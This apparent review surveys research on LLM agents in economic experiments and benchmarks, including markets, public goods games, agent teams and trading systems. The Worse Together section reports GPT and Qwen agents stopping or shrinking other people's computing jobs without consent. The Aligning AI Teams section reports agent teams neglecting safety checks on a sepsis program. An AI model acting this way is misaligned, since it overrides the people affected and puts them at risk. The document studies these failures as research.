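The table compares some typical outcomes with theory, human results and the most the group could have earned. The public goods rows assume self-interested players, a known number of rounds and no punishment.

| Outcome | Fits the theory | Resembles people | Group's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction: prices settle at equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Highest |
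| Share market: price stays at fundamental value | Yes | No | Unaffected |
| Forecasting market: price stays at fundamental value | Yes | No | Highest |
| Forecasting market: repeated booms and crashes | No | Yes | Low |
| Public goods game: nobody contributes | Yes | No | Lowest |
| Public goods game: everyone contributes everything | No | No | Highest |

The double auction is the only game in which all the comparisons agree. Of the three models that Struski and colleagues tested there, GPT-5.4 mini was both the most human-like and the most efficient, so the two goals did not conflict. In a public goods game, a researcher looking for agents that can stand in for people would reject a group that contributes everything, while someone concerned with group welfare would want that result.

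Struski and colleagues call agents aligned with a market institution if they can achieve the outcomes that people achieve in it. This definition works for the double auction, where people do well. But human traders usually produce a bubble in the share market, so agents that price the share correctly would count as misaligned unless we first decide what the market is for. Struski and colleagues also suggest that markets for AI agents might need different rules from markets for people. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the market's design as well as the model.

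In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) point out that some studies of games treat rational play as good and others treat cooperation as good, although the two conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. They propose "litmus tests", which measure how a model trades off two goals without scoring either as correct. In one test, a model assigns tasks to workers, and the most efficient assignment isn't the most equal. Each test also measures whether the model chooses consistently and whether it can pursue a single goal when told to.

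The same checks would help in a public goods game. Researchers could first tell agents to maximize their own earnings, then tell them to maximize the group's. They would interpret how the agents behave without a stated goal only if the agents had managed both, because a model that can't do the arithmetic might otherwise look generous.

More capable models can become more human-like on some questions and more rational on others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 questions from psychology studies of human biases. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer and larger models were more often correct. Gemini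 1.5 Pro got all ten right, and Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. A trader needs both beliefs about the next price and a willingness to take risks, so we can't tell from these results whether a market of better models would be more human-like or more rational.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares fifteen studies and describes the difference between models and people as strikingly consistent, with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium. But a model that is more cooperative than people can also be further from the equilibrium. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is no cooperation, while people cooperated 37 percent of the time. The studies give clearer evidence that models differ from people than of how they differ.

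### Do rankings carry over between designs?

A search found no study that ran the same models through a double auction, a share market, a forecasting market and a public goods game, and the published results overlap too little to fill the gap. Four models (Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) appear in both the share markets of Ouyang and Sui and the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Across these four, accurate pricing has a rank correlation of zero with contributions and 0.2 with earnings. Four models are far too few to establish that the skills are unrelated, but nothing in these results suggests that one score could replace the other.

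In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) audited their own first release, in which they had tried to relate scores across four games involving bluffing, trust, matching words and judging a partner's confidence. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently replaced the empty answers with fixed moves and recorded these as the models' choices. This and similar faults accounted for 35.7 percent of all moves in the word game. After removing the invalid moves, they could no longer tell whether scores in one game were related to scores in another.

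*EconEvals* includes three business tasks that eight models attempted, with one agent working alone in each. The model o4-mini ranked third at buying equipment, fifth at assigning workers and sixth at setting prices. Fish and colleagues suggest that it did best at buying because that task needs the most calculation. The two newest models, however, did well in all three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in two and GPT-5 led in the third. Large differences in capability may therefore hold across tasks, even if the ranking of the other models changes.

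Social dilemmas give a more uniform but less useful result. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models in four of them and found that all consistently chose the selfish action, usually every time, unless the game included a mechanism to support cooperation. A test can't rank models that all get the same score. The pattern also doesn't hold for all models and games. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) contrasts one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were unusually forgiving in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with another in which most models failed to preserve a shared resource.

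The best evidence for consistency comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). It gave models personas with stated priorities, estimated their preferences separately in several games, and found that the estimates correlated strongly across games. Much of this correlation must come from the persona, which stayed the same in every game. But the estimates matched each other even more closely than they matched the stated priorities, so some of each model's departures from its instructions also seem to carry over from one game to another. Agents without a persona would provide a harder test.

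### What a simple laboratory leaves out

Success in a simple market experiment is weaker evidence about real use than failure, because real tasks add difficulties that the experiment removed. In a double auction, the prompt states what the good is worth, the rules fit on a page, and the agent has one goal. If a group still misses profitable trades, the cause can't be a vague user request or a broken tool. But even a failure may not carry over to real use if the experiment's design caused it, for example by limiting the number of turns without telling the agents.

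Agents in real use have tools, work for hours, and serve people whose wishes they have to infer. Their messages can arrive late, and they may lose someone's real money. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that isolated artificial tasks leave open whether simulated markets have any meaningful relation to real ones. They built software that moves the same agent between ten tasks, and simulated a stock market's response to US tariffs. The simulated market moved in the same direction as the real one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random guess about whether a market will rise or fall is right about half the time.

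A model's score on a psychological test may not predict its behavior. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that were designed for people. The scores correlated with each other much as theory predicts, but their correlation with the models' behavior in related tasks was weak or negative. Market experiments may predict behavior better because they record choices rather than opinions, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing models' scores in these markets with their behavior in practical tasks.

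### One agent per person, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who share a limited resource and delegate their requests to AI. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could usually message each other. The shared resources were a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

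The table shows how much of the best possible outcome each arrangement achieved. For the clinic, it gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
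| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did.

In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. A public goods experiment might have led us to expect the more usual problem with a shared resource, that everyone takes too much. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, larger groups also did worse, but because selfish strategies spread.

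The computing task also shows a problem with judging agents by total gain. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value, so a score based on group welfare would reward the interference even though the people affected might reasonably object.

Other failures depended on details that most laboratory games remove. When agents arranged group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the software had shown that agent the message before the order went out in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. In a typical laboratory game, every message arrives before anyone chooses, so no agent can act without seeing one. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the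 agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the check.

In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often offered urgent patients a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Clearer booking instructions raised the team's success from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. So the coordinator's score isn't an upper limit, and part of the team's shortfall came from a reluctance that a prompt could fix. The coordinator also received everyone's requests, an advantage it may not have in practice because people may be unwilling or unable to share one agent.

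### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail as a group when they all work for the same person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided a software project among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one project, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

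The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The agents could not do both on the test set, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of the 28 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445, while the $1,000 budget would pay for treating only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how much of one goal to sacrifice for the other.

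Teams generally put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Since Mythos Preview went from the largest gap to the smallest between two similar software projects, a public goods game is unlikely to predict either result.

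Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, so they were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. In the sepsis project, the single agent's estimated 24-point advantage fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The explanation fits the news project less well. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

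As in a public goods game, checking the finished program takes effort and benefits the whole project, but no agent on these teams earned more by skipping the check. The standard game gives all players the same role and a reason to be selfish, so it can't show what happens when well-meaning agents each do only their assigned part. A modified game could give each agent its own task and let any of them inspect the combined result at a small cost.

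The study also compares teams with what the same model would do alone. Srinivasan and colleagues chose this comparison because they see the single agent as a guide to what a fully informed decision-maker with the right values would do. A team with a low safety score usually had a better cost score, so calling it worse assumes that the single agent made the right trade-off between safety and cost.

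### Real goods and real money

In the office marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude agents representing 69 employees agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three versions of the market only for comparison, and in two of them it randomly gave some people the smaller model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

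The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

The double auctions of Struski and colleagues could not have shown this advantage, because all the traders in a market used the same model. Measuring efficiency wouldn't have revealed it either, since a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. A suitable test would be a laboratory market with two models, with earnings measured separately for each.

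One agent in the office market also made a mistake that induced values rule out. It bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. But without induced values, Anthropic couldn't calculate how much of the possible gain the market achieved.

In a small market of volunteers from one company, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, after accounting for the seller's asking price, on the sale price. By contrast, wording had large effects in some laboratory games. Smaller effects could have gone undetected in a market of this size and makeup.

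*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger record, drawn from two trading systems that the researchers' own group built. In the first, users gave real cryptocurrency to 3,505 agents, which traded twelve memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies) for 21 days in early 2026. All the agents ran on the same Qwen3 model. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. There were also 3,878 waves of selling, in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. Only 16.2 percent of the agents made a profit.

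Hansen and Lee's herding experiment would have suggested the opposite, since its agents almost never copied other traders. But the memecoin agents may not have been copying either. They all ran on the same model, so they could have reached the same decision separately. The rules also made losses and sudden selling more likely, because each trade cost 2.3 percent and the system periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

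In the second system, agents mostly traded with simulated money at live prices. A list of the three assets that had gained most clearly affected what they bought. They bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which the list left out. How much they borrowed depended heavily on a risk setting that users chose.

Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 saved situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In laboratory markets, by contrast, models given identical prompts differ greatly. The settings and display may matter more than the model once agents are in use, but a replay isn't enough to establish this, because the model's decisions never affect the next situation. Short-term cryptocurrency prices may also be too unpredictable for a better model to perform measurably better.

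### Tests designed for AI agents

Researchers have also built economic tests specifically for AI models. In the pricing task of *EconEvals*, an agent sets prices for 100 periods while demand changes in a pattern it has to discover. Its score is

profit in the last 50 periods / highest possible profit in those periods

A formula that the agent never sees determines the best prices, so the test keeps the main advantage of a laboratory market, which is a known right answer. Fish and colleagues can also generate new versions with more products, so answers are harder to memorize and the test can get more difficult as models improve. They contrast this with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business whose score has no upper limit, so nobody can tell how close a model is to the best possible result.

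The main *EconEvals* tasks involve one agent at a time, so they don't measure group behavior. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead puts 20 different models in one market as competing shopkeepers. The agents bid for stock, set prices and write advertising slogans. A program compares each slogan with a hidden description of each buyer, and the result affects whether the buyer sees that shop.

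This experiment is closer to commerce, but its scores are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest profit, while o3 made little more than a third as much but met 42 percent of demand to Gemini's 22 percent. Zheng and colleagues give no theoretical maximum or human result, so we can't tell whether even Gemini did well. Each score also depends on the 19 competitors, and replacing a few of them could change the ranking. The slogans probably explain little of the difference in profits, because all the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for matching buyers.

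Tests on recent stock prices guard best against memorization. *StockBench* (2025) used four months of market data from after the models' training. Most models beat buying and holding, which returned 0.4 percent, and reasoning models weren't consistently better than others. *When Agents Trade* (2025) used live markets, and no model did best on every asset. But nobody knows what the right prices were in these tests, and a single period can favor one trading style by luck.

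| Test | What it compares agents with | Do the agents affect each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory markets | Theory and, in many cases, people | Yes |
| *EconEvals*, main tasks | Best possible result | No |
| *Market-Bench* | Competing models | Yes |
| *StockBench* | Buying and holding | No |
| *Worse Together*, computing budget | Best possible result and one coordinator | Yes |

The computing task of Paliskara and colleagues shows that a test can resemble real work and still have a known best result, which they found by checking every combination of jobs that fit the budget. The task has no human baseline, and its realism makes it expensive to run. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through all 74 scenarios they plan to release takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Few researchers could afford to repeat that for many models and prompts.
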